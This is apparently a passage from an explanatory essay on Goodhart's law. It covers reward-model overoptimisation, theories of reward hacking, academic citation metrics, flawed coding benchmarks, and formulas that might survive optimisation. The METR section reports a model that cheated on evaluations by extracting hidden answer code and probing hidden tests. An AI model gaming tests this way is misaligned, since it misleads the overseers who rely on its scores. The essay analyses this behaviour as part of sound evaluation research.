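Their explanation treats the answers' gold scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. The gain then has two limits. The first is the √(2K) standard deviations given earlier. The second depends on the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is on average at most √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons, all relevant to the question being answered, the gain can't exceed about 5.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit by only about 8%.

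This confirms the early square-root rise and suggests letting the divergence grow with log M. The theory is less informative about the fall, because its limit on what anyone could gain from a given set of comparisons levels off where Gao and colleagues saw the gold score decline. The new experiments also used only selection among answers or reweighting to optimise, so they don't retest the reinforcement learning formula. Their gold standard is still a model.

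### Low average error

In best-of-n selection, a small average error limits the damage from optimising a proxy, though it doesn't make the proxy safe to optimise, as the case of one error in a million showed. Suppose a reward model's average error, ignoring sign, is 0.01 over the original language model's answers. Best-of-n selection can make any given answer at most n times as likely as before, because the answer has only n chances to appear. The average error among the chosen answers is therefore at most 0.01n. For n = 10 this limit is 0.1, which may be acceptable. For n = 1,000 it is 10, which is no help if rewards run from 0 to 1, because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

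The errors may be much smaller than this limit, but the average error alone can't show that they are. Reinforcement learning is harder to limit in this way because it can make an answer billions of times more likely.

A high correlation gives no guarantee either. For a target with an upper and lower limit and errors with a power-law tail, such as 1/x³, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once one keeps a smaller share of cases than roughly

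√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target over all cases. With a correlation of 0.99, this is 14%. To select the top 1% safely, one would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is specific to this setting. When the target also had a heavy tail, though a lighter one than the error's, the harm began only at a far stricter level of selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a system that recommends content. The proxy and the target used the same formula for the user's satisfaction, but the proxy underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes. The correlation between proxy and target was 0.8. The highest target value was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy value had a target value of 986, less than 2% of that. They call this result suggestive but not compelling, which seems right for such a simple model. But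 the simulation does include the system's effect on the user's tastes, which a test on fixed past data would miss.

### When can two rewards never come apart?

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a pair of rewards, one the proxy and the other the target, "unhackable" if the proxy can never rise while the target falls. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of that work, this condition is very restrictive because, apart from trivial cases, the two rewards have to put all policies in the same order, where a policy is a rule by which a system chooses its actions, possibly at random.

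It isn't enough for the rewards to agree about individual outcomes. Suppose a service recommends one film each evening.

| Film | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 1 | 2 |
| Excellent | 3 | 3 |

The proxy and the target rank the films in the same order. But a service that alternates between poor and excellent films averages 1.5 on both measures, while one that always picks a decent film averages 1 on the target and 2 on the proxy. Switching from alternating to always picking a decent film therefore raises the proxy and lowers the target.

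Two rewards can put individual outcomes in the same order but put averages in a different order, as variance and standard deviation can. When a system can mix outcomes in any proportion, two rewards agree about every mixture only if one is a rescaling of the other, as Celsius is of Fahrenheit, or if one gives every outcome the same value. This pair would be unhackable if the service had to show the same kind of film every evening.

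The condition is stricter than most people need. A service that fully maximises the proxy in the table shows only excellent films, which also maximises the target. When a pair is hackable, a harmful change is possible, but whether an optimiser makes it depends on where the optimiser starts and which direction it moves.

### Hitting a wall

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues study the path an optimiser takes. They describe each policy by how often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there. The descriptions of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of this account, problems start when optimisation reaches a face along which the proxy and true rewards disagree.

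For example, a website might have room for 12 stories a day and pay its editor by clicks. A celebrity story brings 2 units of clicks and gives readers 1 unit of value, while an investigation brings 1 unit of clicks and gives readers 2 units of value. The editor starts with an empty page and adds two celebrity stories for every investigation.

| Celebrity stories | Investigations | Clicks | Value to readers |
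|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| 12 | 0 | 24 | 12 |

While the page has room, every new story adds both clicks and value. Once it is full, the editor can get more clicks only by replacing investigations with celebrity stories, and each replacement adds a click and removes a unit of value.

The clicks and value that each kind of story brings stay constant throughout, and there are no measurement errors, heavy-tailed or otherwise. The turning point comes from the limit on space. The teacher who ran out of hours faced a similar limit, but here the turn is sudden, and the editor can predict it by counting the empty slots. In a language model, however, the solid has an enormous number of dimensions and faces, and nobody can list them in advance.

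### How many bits does a safe proxy need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy consider a much more capable optimiser. In their model, a designer first fixes a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The AI system then learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define a catastrophic result as one that falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. In the higher one, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the lower one, a superintelligent robot maximises an arbitrary goal and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

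They prove that keeping the system above the threshold requires a minimum amount of mutual information between the proxy and the designer's real preferences. In their toy version, one outcome in a million is safe, and the outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. Since the designer can't know which, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group. Identifying one safe outcome in a million takes about 20 bits, so the proxy needs about 20,000 bits for all the groups.

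In the general case, the designer must likewise supply the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case some prove unachievable. For a system that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the system might need millions or billions of alternatives, which is more information than any designer could supply.

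The first of these figures seems too high. A full record of everything that happens to a company's software may well take terabytes, but the theorem concerns only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe, that takes about 20 bits, however long each record is. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare, which the example does not establish.

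The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help. Their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are achievable or none are. That seems not to hold for a broad group such as "the power stays on". A capable system could probably achieve some version of it in almost any circumstances, so the designer would need far fewer alternatives.

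Even so, a large information requirement would be hard to meet with human comparisons alone, since each supplies at most one bit. The 300,000 comparisons in the 2026 experiment supply less than 40 kilobytes in total. But under the theorem, the information can come from any source, and a reward model built on a language model may have learned a great deal about human preferences from ordinary text.

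The theorem doesn't directly cover systems that maximise imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that companies often stop training early and then deploy a system with frozen parameters, which isn't explicitly maximising a reward. They leave open when frozen systems are safe, and whether a designer could avoid catastrophe by continually updating the proxy.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If the designer can supply any bits of information at all, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation that beat the best policy available without information. The proof requires only that some uninformed policies are better than others. The result doesn't identify the right level of optimisation, and the best uninformed policy may be no better than the robot lying on the floor. But a proxy can still be useful to a limited optimiser even if it is too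 crude for a perfect one.

### Is the strong case the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption. They argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model can represent only some functions, it learns from limited data, and training stops before finding the best solution. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developers want. They conclude that some difference between what developers intend and how the model behaves is unavoidable, and that a strong Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Since nobody can find the breaking point in advance, they want a limit on optimisation, warning that without one developers could lose control of such systems.

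The first half of this argument is convincing, but it also makes perfect maximisers less realistic. If training always falls short of its objective, a theorem about a system that maximises its proxy exactly doesn't directly apply to trained models. Falling short could make a model less dangerous by keeping it away from the proxy's extremes, or more dangerous by giving it a different goal that it pursues competently. Maier and colleagues emphasise the second possibility.

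Their case for the strong regime rests on plausibility. They say that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so the error has many ways to grow and probably has a heavier tail than the target. But having many sources of error doesn't by itself produce a heavy tail, because the sum of any fixed number of light-tailed errors is still light-tailed. A heavy tail needs at least one source that occasionally produces enormous errors, or a process in which earlier errors make later ones larger, as when a recommendation system changes the tastes it is meant to satisfy. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined showed no clear sign of a heavy tail, although neither was part of a system that acts in the world.

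Maier and colleagues are right that the breaking point can't be calculated from the proxy alone. Gao and colleagues could predict it in their experiments only because they could check the gold score at any time. Someone who can check the target only occasionally, and with effort, is in between. They may not know beforehand where the target score will peak, but they can notice when they have passed the peak and go back, provided the damage by then is small enough to undo.

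## What has happened when real measures were optimised?

Optimisation can make a measure stop tracking its target, but some measures were already poor before anyone tried to raise them, which Braganza and colleagues call an open failure. Telling these cases apart requires a separate check on the target from both before and after people began to pursue the measure. Researchers rarely have one, so most real cases have more than one possible explanation.

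### Papers and citations

Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish and how often those papers are cited. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, looked for signs that researchers had started to aim at these numbers. They analysed records of over 120 million papers, mostly using the 22 million with a standard identifier and at least five references.

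| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 1.41 (1900) | 4.51 (2014) |
| Pages per paper | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 (2014) |
| Papers that cite an author's own earlier work | 3.67% (1950) | 8.29% (2014) |
| Papers published in a career's first ten years | 1.55 (starting in 1950) | 4.05 (starting in 2000) |

Fire and Guestrin conclude that Goodhart's law applies to academic publishing. They argue that researchers can put their names on more papers in the same time by writing shorter ones with more co-authors. They also suggest that researchers are publishing poorer papers, because the number of papers that nobody cites within five years has risen sharply. But the share of papers that go uncited has fallen, because the total number of papers has grown even faster.

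These figures show that habits have changed, but none of them measures the quality of research, so they don't show that counting papers or citations has become a worse guide to quality. Some of the changes may not matter much. For example, reference lists have grown longer, which raises everyone's citation counts, but if the counts all rise in proportion, researchers' ranking stays the same.

The growth in papers per researcher also has a rival explanation, which is that papers now have more co-authors. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, studied over 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. In recent decades researchers have put their names on more papers early in their careers, but the increase disappears if one divides the credit for each paper among its authors. According to *Beyond genuine collaboration*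 (2026), this adjusted rate has fallen in several disciplines since the 1980s.

If four researchers who each write one paper a year start putting all four names on every paper, each gets credit for four papers a year, though the group still produces only four. A raw count then exaggerates each researcher's output, even if they all work on every paper.

Articles can gain co-authors without each researcher publishing more of them. At the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the number of authors per article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020. But *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* finds that the average number of articles per young researcher stayed at 3.6, and that later cohorts were first author on fewer of them.

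*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (2022) compares citations with signs of quality in the behavioural and brain sciences, such as whether papers report their statistics correctly and whether other researchers can replicate the results. Neither a paper's citations nor its journal's impact factor, which measures how often the journal's articles are cited, was meaningfully related to any of these signs. That fits Goodhart's law, but the paper notes that there is no evidence that citations were ever a reasonable proxy for quality, and a measure that had never tracked quality would give the same result.

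### The h-index and scientific awards

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to combine the number of a researcher's papers with their citations. It is the largest number h for which the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) checked the h-index against scientific awards, such as Nobel prizes and memberships of national academies, for each year. They took 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics, and ranked them by h-index and by number of awards. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when both rankings put every pair of researchers in the same order, and 0 when they put as many pairs in the same order as in opposite orders.

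In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average τ across all four fields and two citation databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

The fall came within fifteen years of Hirsch's proposal, as one might expect if researchers were chasing the index, but longer author lists may also have contributed. The highly cited physicists had an average of 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. ATLAS, a giant particle physics experiment at CERN, lists every member of the collaboration on every paper, so anyone who joins will get a high h-index. This authorship rule can weaken the link between the h-index and awards even if nobody is trying to game the index. Longer author lists can't be the whole explanation, though, because the decline remained when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors.

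The comparison has two other weaknesses. Koltun and Hafner chose the researchers by their total citations at the end of the period, and selecting people for high scores tends to weaken correlations among those selected, so a τ of zero among the most cited physicists doesn't mean the h-index is useless for comparing less cited ones. The second weakness is that awards are also a proxy. At most three people can share a Nobel prize in physics, so most members of a team of 3,000 can't win one however good their work is. Koltun and Hafner repeated the analysis with random subsets of the awards and got similar results, but this wouldn't correct a bias that most awards share.

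The h-index also has a fault unrelated to gaming. *Becoming metrics literate* points out that two researchers can swap ranks after adding the same number of equally cited papers. Suppose Ann has four papers with 4 citations each and Ben has three papers with 6 citations each, so Ann leads by 4 to 3. If each then publishes three more papers that get 6 citations each, Ann's index stays at 4 and Ben's rises to 6. This fault follows from the index's definition, so it could have been worked out by hand in 2005. By 2011, *The Hirsch index* was also warning that collaboration and self-citation could inflate the index.

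Koltun and Hafner found that another version of the index, h-frac, remained much more reliable. It divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index, so a paper with 3,000 authors and 600 citations gives each author only a fifth of a citation. H-frac had an average τ of 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. It also predicted awards five years ahead about equally well over time, with values of 0.34 in 1994, 0.36 in 2004 and 0.33 in 2014.

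However, h-frac has been tested only by a change in how scientists publish. Hardly anyone uses it for hiring or funding, so researchers have had little reason to try to raise their scores. If committees adopted it, a professor could improve his score by leaving a student's name off a paper. Koltun and Hafner found no sign that h-frac unfairly penalises collaboration, and several of the physicists with the highest scores average four to six authors per paper, but these findings describe researchers who weren't trying to maximise it.

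### A legal model that stopped answering

In an experiment, researchers can choose a proxy and see what happens when they optimise it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, whether or not its answer was right.

On 320 separate questions, the model gave the right answer 50% of the time before training and 7% afterwards. Its average response grew from 107 words to 193, but the share of responses that ended with a usable "yes" or "no" fell from 90% to 11%. When the model gave a usable answer, it was right about 66% of the time after training, compared with 56% before. The trained model gave only about 35 usable answers, too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

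Sahoo and Shenk present a proof that never answering is the best policy under this reward. But under the proof's main assumption, a long response gets the same reward with or without an answer, so the reward favours leaving the answer out only because of the length limit. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the instructions put the answer at the end, and the reward kept rising for lengths well beyond the limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many probably ran out of space before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this from a learned tendency not to answer, and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it. They also trained only one model, once.

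During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The running correlation between the two also stayed near zero throughout, ending at −0.02. The proxy had therefore never tracked the target, so optimisation had no good relationship to break. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the target score rose before it fell. Optimising the useless proxy here was still harmful, because the untrained model had at least answered most questions.

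The flat line for the true reward is also misleading. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average zero. On the 320 test questions, the average true reward works out at about 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards, a small change even though the model had almost stopped answering. When nearly every response scores 0, there is also little variation from which to calculate the running correlation. Counting a missing answer as a failure would have made the collapse obvious.

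### Three estimates from one set of runs

The treatment of unusual responses matters even more in METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tests advanced AI systems and estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how many hours a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its submission included code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

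| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which underestimates the model if it could have done some of those tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out assumes that the model's results on the other runs predict how it would have done on these, and it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

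METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged, partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. The three rules would give almost the same estimate for a model that rarely cheated. But METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, so the estimate depended heavily on the choice of rule. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

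The evaluation was not fully independent, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

### Two coding benchmarks

A benchmark can also be unreliable because its tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems based on bug reports from real software projects. A model is given a report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model hasn't seen. AI companies quickly adopted the score as a standard way to compare their models.

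OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had not consistently solved. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem never mentioned that name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't specify.

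These faults were there from the beginning, but they mattered more as models improved. If a model fails 70% of the problems, most of those failures are probably real errors, but if it fails only 20%, faulty tests could account for most of the failures.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores instead of lowering them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. Another sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

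Thirty-one problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI didn't work out how much of that rise came from problems the models had seen. This could have happened without developers intending it, since they train models on public code for other reasons. But it is still the kind of failure optimisation causes, because the training that raised the scores also made them less informative.

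OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests rejected good solutions, and others were so incomplete that they accepted unfinished solutions. The engineers saw incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was less likely to find such tests because it covered only problems that a model had trouble passing.

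OpenAI did both audits, and it sells models that people compare using these scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels that benchmark "Flawed" after a separate review, which gives the first audit some outside support. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced the SWE-bench Pro score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This makes the score more credible as a record of which tests the model passed, but it doesn't show that the tests were sound.

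### How much of the improvement was real?

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 tasks solved to 587. The audit's figures limit how much of the rise could be due to broken tasks. The improvement on the sound tasks would be smallest if the first model had passed no broken tasks and the latest had passed all of them.

| | 200 broken tasks | 249 broken tasks |
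|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest possible pass rate on sound tasks at the start | 32% | 35% |
| Lowest possible pass rate on sound tasks at the end | 73% | 70% |

Even then, the pass rate on sound tasks would have roughly doubled. The calculation assumes that the audit's count of broken tasks is correct, although the detailed reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. It also doesn't rule out that models had seen some of the sound tasks. In February, OpenAI found that such exposure was much rarer for SWE-bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word, but newer models may have seen more.

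This benchmark is better evidence than h-frac that a measure can stay informative while people optimise it, because developers were competing to raise the score. It exaggerated some abilities and hid others, but a large part of the rise in scores probably reflected real improvement. A developer could reasonably have used it to choose between a model that scored 23% and one that scored 80%, but not between two models a few points apart.

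Measures that still work after being optimised may be more common than published studies suggest, because people are more likely to investigate a measure when they suspect something is wrong with it. OpenAI started to question SWE-bench Verified when progress on it slowed, and Fire and Guestrin set out to look for Goodhart's law.

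## Can any measure withstand optimisation?

SWE-bench Pro stayed partly informative while developers competed to score well on it. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues for the much stronger claim that some formulas keep working however hard anyone optimises them. He calls such a formula a True Name, and his example is zero mutual information as a guarantee of secrecy. He suspects many people assume that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will fail under enough pressure because finding a True Name is so rare that most have never seen it done.

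### Why a right definition survives

Wentworth's essay originally described a True Name as a sufficiently precise formula. One commenter objected that precision is often the opposite of generality. Surviving optimisation seemed to the commenter a better description, but only a consequence of having the right definition. Inertia makes things hard to push, for example, but "hard to push" is not a definition of inertia. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that robustness isn't what makes a True Name right, though he thought it might be enough to identify one.

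Withstanding optimisation probably isn't enough for a formula to capture a concept. An editor's marks for essays are safe to optimise if they are always nearly right, but nothing else about good essays follows from them. Wentworth's own "acid test" is to show, by mathematics and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

Often these properties are links to other concepts. Wentworth imagines somebody in 1665 trying to define force. They could measure it by how far it stretches a spring, but we are confident in the modern definition because of the law that force equals mass times acceleration. To find that law, they would also have needed good definitions of mass and acceleration. He expects that defining human values would likewise require definitions of goals, optimisation and a person's picture of the world.

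### Can anyone show that nothing leaks?

Some readers doubted that even mutual information passes the test, because nobody can confirm from a sample that it is zero. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin three times, and both get heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, so their mutual information is zero. But probabilities estimated from these tosses imply that the coins always match, which gives a mutual information of 0.92 bits. With three tosses each, the estimate is above zero 56% of the time.

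More tosses bring the estimated mutual information between two unrelated coins close to zero, but more data may not help with long signals. Suppose a device uses a fixed table with no pattern to turn each random 128-bit secret into a different 128-bit signal. An engineer who records a million secrets and their signals will almost certainly see no repeats. Two unrelated random sources would look the same, so the sample can't show whether the mutual information is 0 or 128 bits.

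Wentworth replied that engineers don't have to measure an arbitrary device. No program can work out whether any given program eventually stops, but programmers still write programs that clearly stop. Likewise, engineers can choose a design for which they can prove that nothing leaks.

The one-time pad is such a design. The sender and receiver share a pad, a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender writes 1 wherever the pad and the message differ and 0 wherever they match. For any intercepted text and any possible message, exactly one pad would have turned that message into that text. All pads are equally likely, so intercepting the text doesn't change the odds of any message, and proving this requires no sample.

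The critic answered that a physical device, unlike a mathematical design, is a black box, and that any two parts close enough to affect each other will share some information, so the true figure is never exactly zero. Another commenter thought this exaggerated our ignorance of hardware, because engineers who ask for zero mean zero within some tolerance, and a thick enough lead wall will usually achieve that.

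Mutual information works well with a tolerance, because a small value limits what an adversary can gain. If a device sends a signal that carries at most 0.0001 bits about a yes-or-no secret with even odds, then by a standard inequality the chance of guessing the secret rises from 50% to at most 50.6%. But if the device sends ten thousand such signals about the same secret, each with fresh noise, the limit on the total leak is 1 bit, which is the whole secret. The tolerance therefore has to apply to all the signals the device will ever send, taken together.

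### Channels outside the model

A proof about the radio signal also doesn't cover vibrations, or magnetic coupling between parts that the engineers treated as separate. Even if the engineers check every channel, they may miss a leak if they check each one alone. Suppose a device's power use is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its radio signal is 1 when the power use differs from a bit of the key and 0 when they match. An attacker who measures both can work out the bit, though neither measurement reveals it alone.

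| Key | Power use | Radio signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the radio signal and the power use each have zero mutual information with the key. But an enemy who observes both can read the key. The formula detects this leak when applied to both signals together, since the mutual information between the key and the pair is 1 bit. The one-time pad can fail in a similar way. If the sender uses a pad twice, an enemy can compare the two intercepted texts bit by bit, which cancels the pad and shows where the two messages differ.

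One reader offered a more careful defence of Wentworth's example. Engineers can overlook a channel, or overlook a way to exploit a channel they know about. Zero correlation left them open to attacks using fourth-order statistics in a known channel. Zero mutual information rules out every way of exploiting the channels in the model, including methods nobody has invented yet. The proof also leaves a short list of assumptions to check, such as that the pad is random, secret and used only once. Wentworth added that if a device leaks despite the proof, one of the assumptions must be false, so the engineers discover a problem they hadn't suspected.

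The same reader conceded that this defence fails if True Names are supposed to make a plan safe against unlimited optimisation. That seems right, because a strong enough adversary will attack the assumptions. A formula can still withstand any amount of optimisation inside the model, but it doesn't protect against optimisation that finds a way outside it. Another commenter thought this mattered less for AI than the example suggests. The example is about keeping a secret from an enemy, whereas alignment researchers hope to build systems that are on our side and help correct flaws in the plan.

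### Information nobody can use

Mutual information can also count too much. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random 128-bit number X, publishes 256-bit hashes of X and X + 1, and then deletes X. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every number until one gave the first hash, then calculate the second. The two hashes therefore share about 128 bits of information, but they look unrelated to any real observer.

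Correlation misses links that an adversary could use. Mutual information errs in the other direction, by including links that nobody can use. Overestimating a leak is safer for secrecy than underestimating it, but a rule based on mutual information would forbid most modern encryption. Suppose a sender encrypts a message containing a million bits of information with a 128-bit key. Someone who intercepts the ciphertext has at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the message, so the ciphertext carries at least 999,872 bits of information about it. Reducing this to zero would require a key as long as the message, as in a one-time pad.

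Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for observers with limited computing time. Imagine sending some data in two parts. The first is a program that predicts the data, and the second is whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data from the program's predictions. The program must run within a time limit T. Among all such programs, one chooses the program P that minimises the total length,

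|P| + E[log₂ (1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. For the best program, the first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random. The table compares these with Shannon's entropy for three kinds of data, each a million bits long.

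| Data | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very small |
| Alternating 0s and 1s, starting with either | 1 bit | About 1 bit | Very small |
| Output of a good pseudorandom generator with a random 128-bit seed | 128 bits | Almost 1,000,000 bits | Very small |

The third row follows from a theorem about observers limited to polynomial time, a standard definition of feasible computation. Similarly, if the hash function is as good as cryptographers hope, knowing the first hash barely helps such an observer describe the second. Time-bounded entropy matches this intuition, while epiplexity measures how much there is to learn.

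A secrecy rule based on time-bounded entropy would allow short keys, but its guarantee would be weaker because it would cover only adversaries within the time limit and depend on the unproved assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Time-bounded entropy is still an average, so it would give a high score to the 65-bit key that an attacker can guess on the first attempt half the time.

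The definition also limits how long a program can run, but not how long it takes to find the program. Suppose a generator produced the data from one fixed seed. A short program containing the seed would predict every bit, so the definition would count the data as hardly random, even if no observer could ever find that program. The theorem avoids this by treating the seed as random. Similarly, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that a risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of financial crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulator's output can collapse once the learner has its code. As with the radio signal and the power use, the formula gives a sensible answer only after someone has decided what the observer knows.

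### What the epiplexity experiments found

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their rougher method adds up how far a network's loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data, is above its final value throughout training. The total is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. It is high for data with a lot to learn. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another, is usually 2 to 10 times slower. The rough estimates tend to be several times larger than the rigorous ones, but the two methods mostly rank data sets similarly.

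One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule based on the states of each cell and its neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

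In Shannon's theory, none of these rules can create information, because the starting row determines the result. But for a limited observer, rule 30 creates randomness and rule 54 creates something to learn.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves before the final board or with the board first. Shannon's entropy is the same for both orders. The board-first order is harder because the model must work out the moves from the board, and it had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After some further training, models that had learned from the board-first order solved chess puzzles about as well as those trained on the moves-first order, and were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

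Web text had more epiplexity than chess games. Small images had the least, and over 99% of their information looked random. This may help explain why training on text carries over to other tasks better than training on images does.

More computing power doesn't always raise epiplexity. In a further test with rule 54, epiplexity rose at first and then fell abruptly, probably because the models eventually had enough computing power to apply the rule step by step and no longer needed to learn complicated shortcuts.

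These results suggest that epiplexity often accompanies useful learning, but many proxies that later failed also tracked their targets at first. The closest test under optimisation pressure used an existing method that shifts a language model's training towards the data it is learning fastest, which comes close to optimising the rough estimate of epiplexity. Both epiplexity and the model's scores on other tasks rose. Stronger pressure could still produce useless data. For example, someone paid for high epiplexity could invent ten-digit telephone numbers for a million people and repeat the list many times. The best program would have to store the numbers, which would take about 33 million bits, but learning them would not help a model with other tasks.

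Finzi and colleagues accept that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its relevance to any task. It may therefore be a good formula for learnable structure but only a proxy for the value of data. Epiplexity may also be hard to optimise strongly for now, since *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method of estimating it naturally gives a low-compute signal for training a model directly.

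Usable information still has several rival formulas. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) discusses epiplexity alongside predictive V-information, an earlier measure that also depends on the observer's computing power. Finzi and colleagues object that the earlier measure limits the time a model takes to make predictions but not the time needed to find the model. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also uses the word "epiplexity" in two senses, for a time-limited description length and for the mutual information between an agent's state and its environment.

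### Is there a formula for "crab"?

The concept of information may be unusually easy to capture in a formula. One commenter asked what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be. Wentworth's answer for vague concepts is that the formula should be vague where the concept is. A formula for "crab" could give each animal a number between 0 and 1 for how readily people call it a crab. This might describe ordinary usage very well, but if somebody paid for high scores, breeders would produce animals that nobody had ever classified, and past usage wouldn't settle how to score them.

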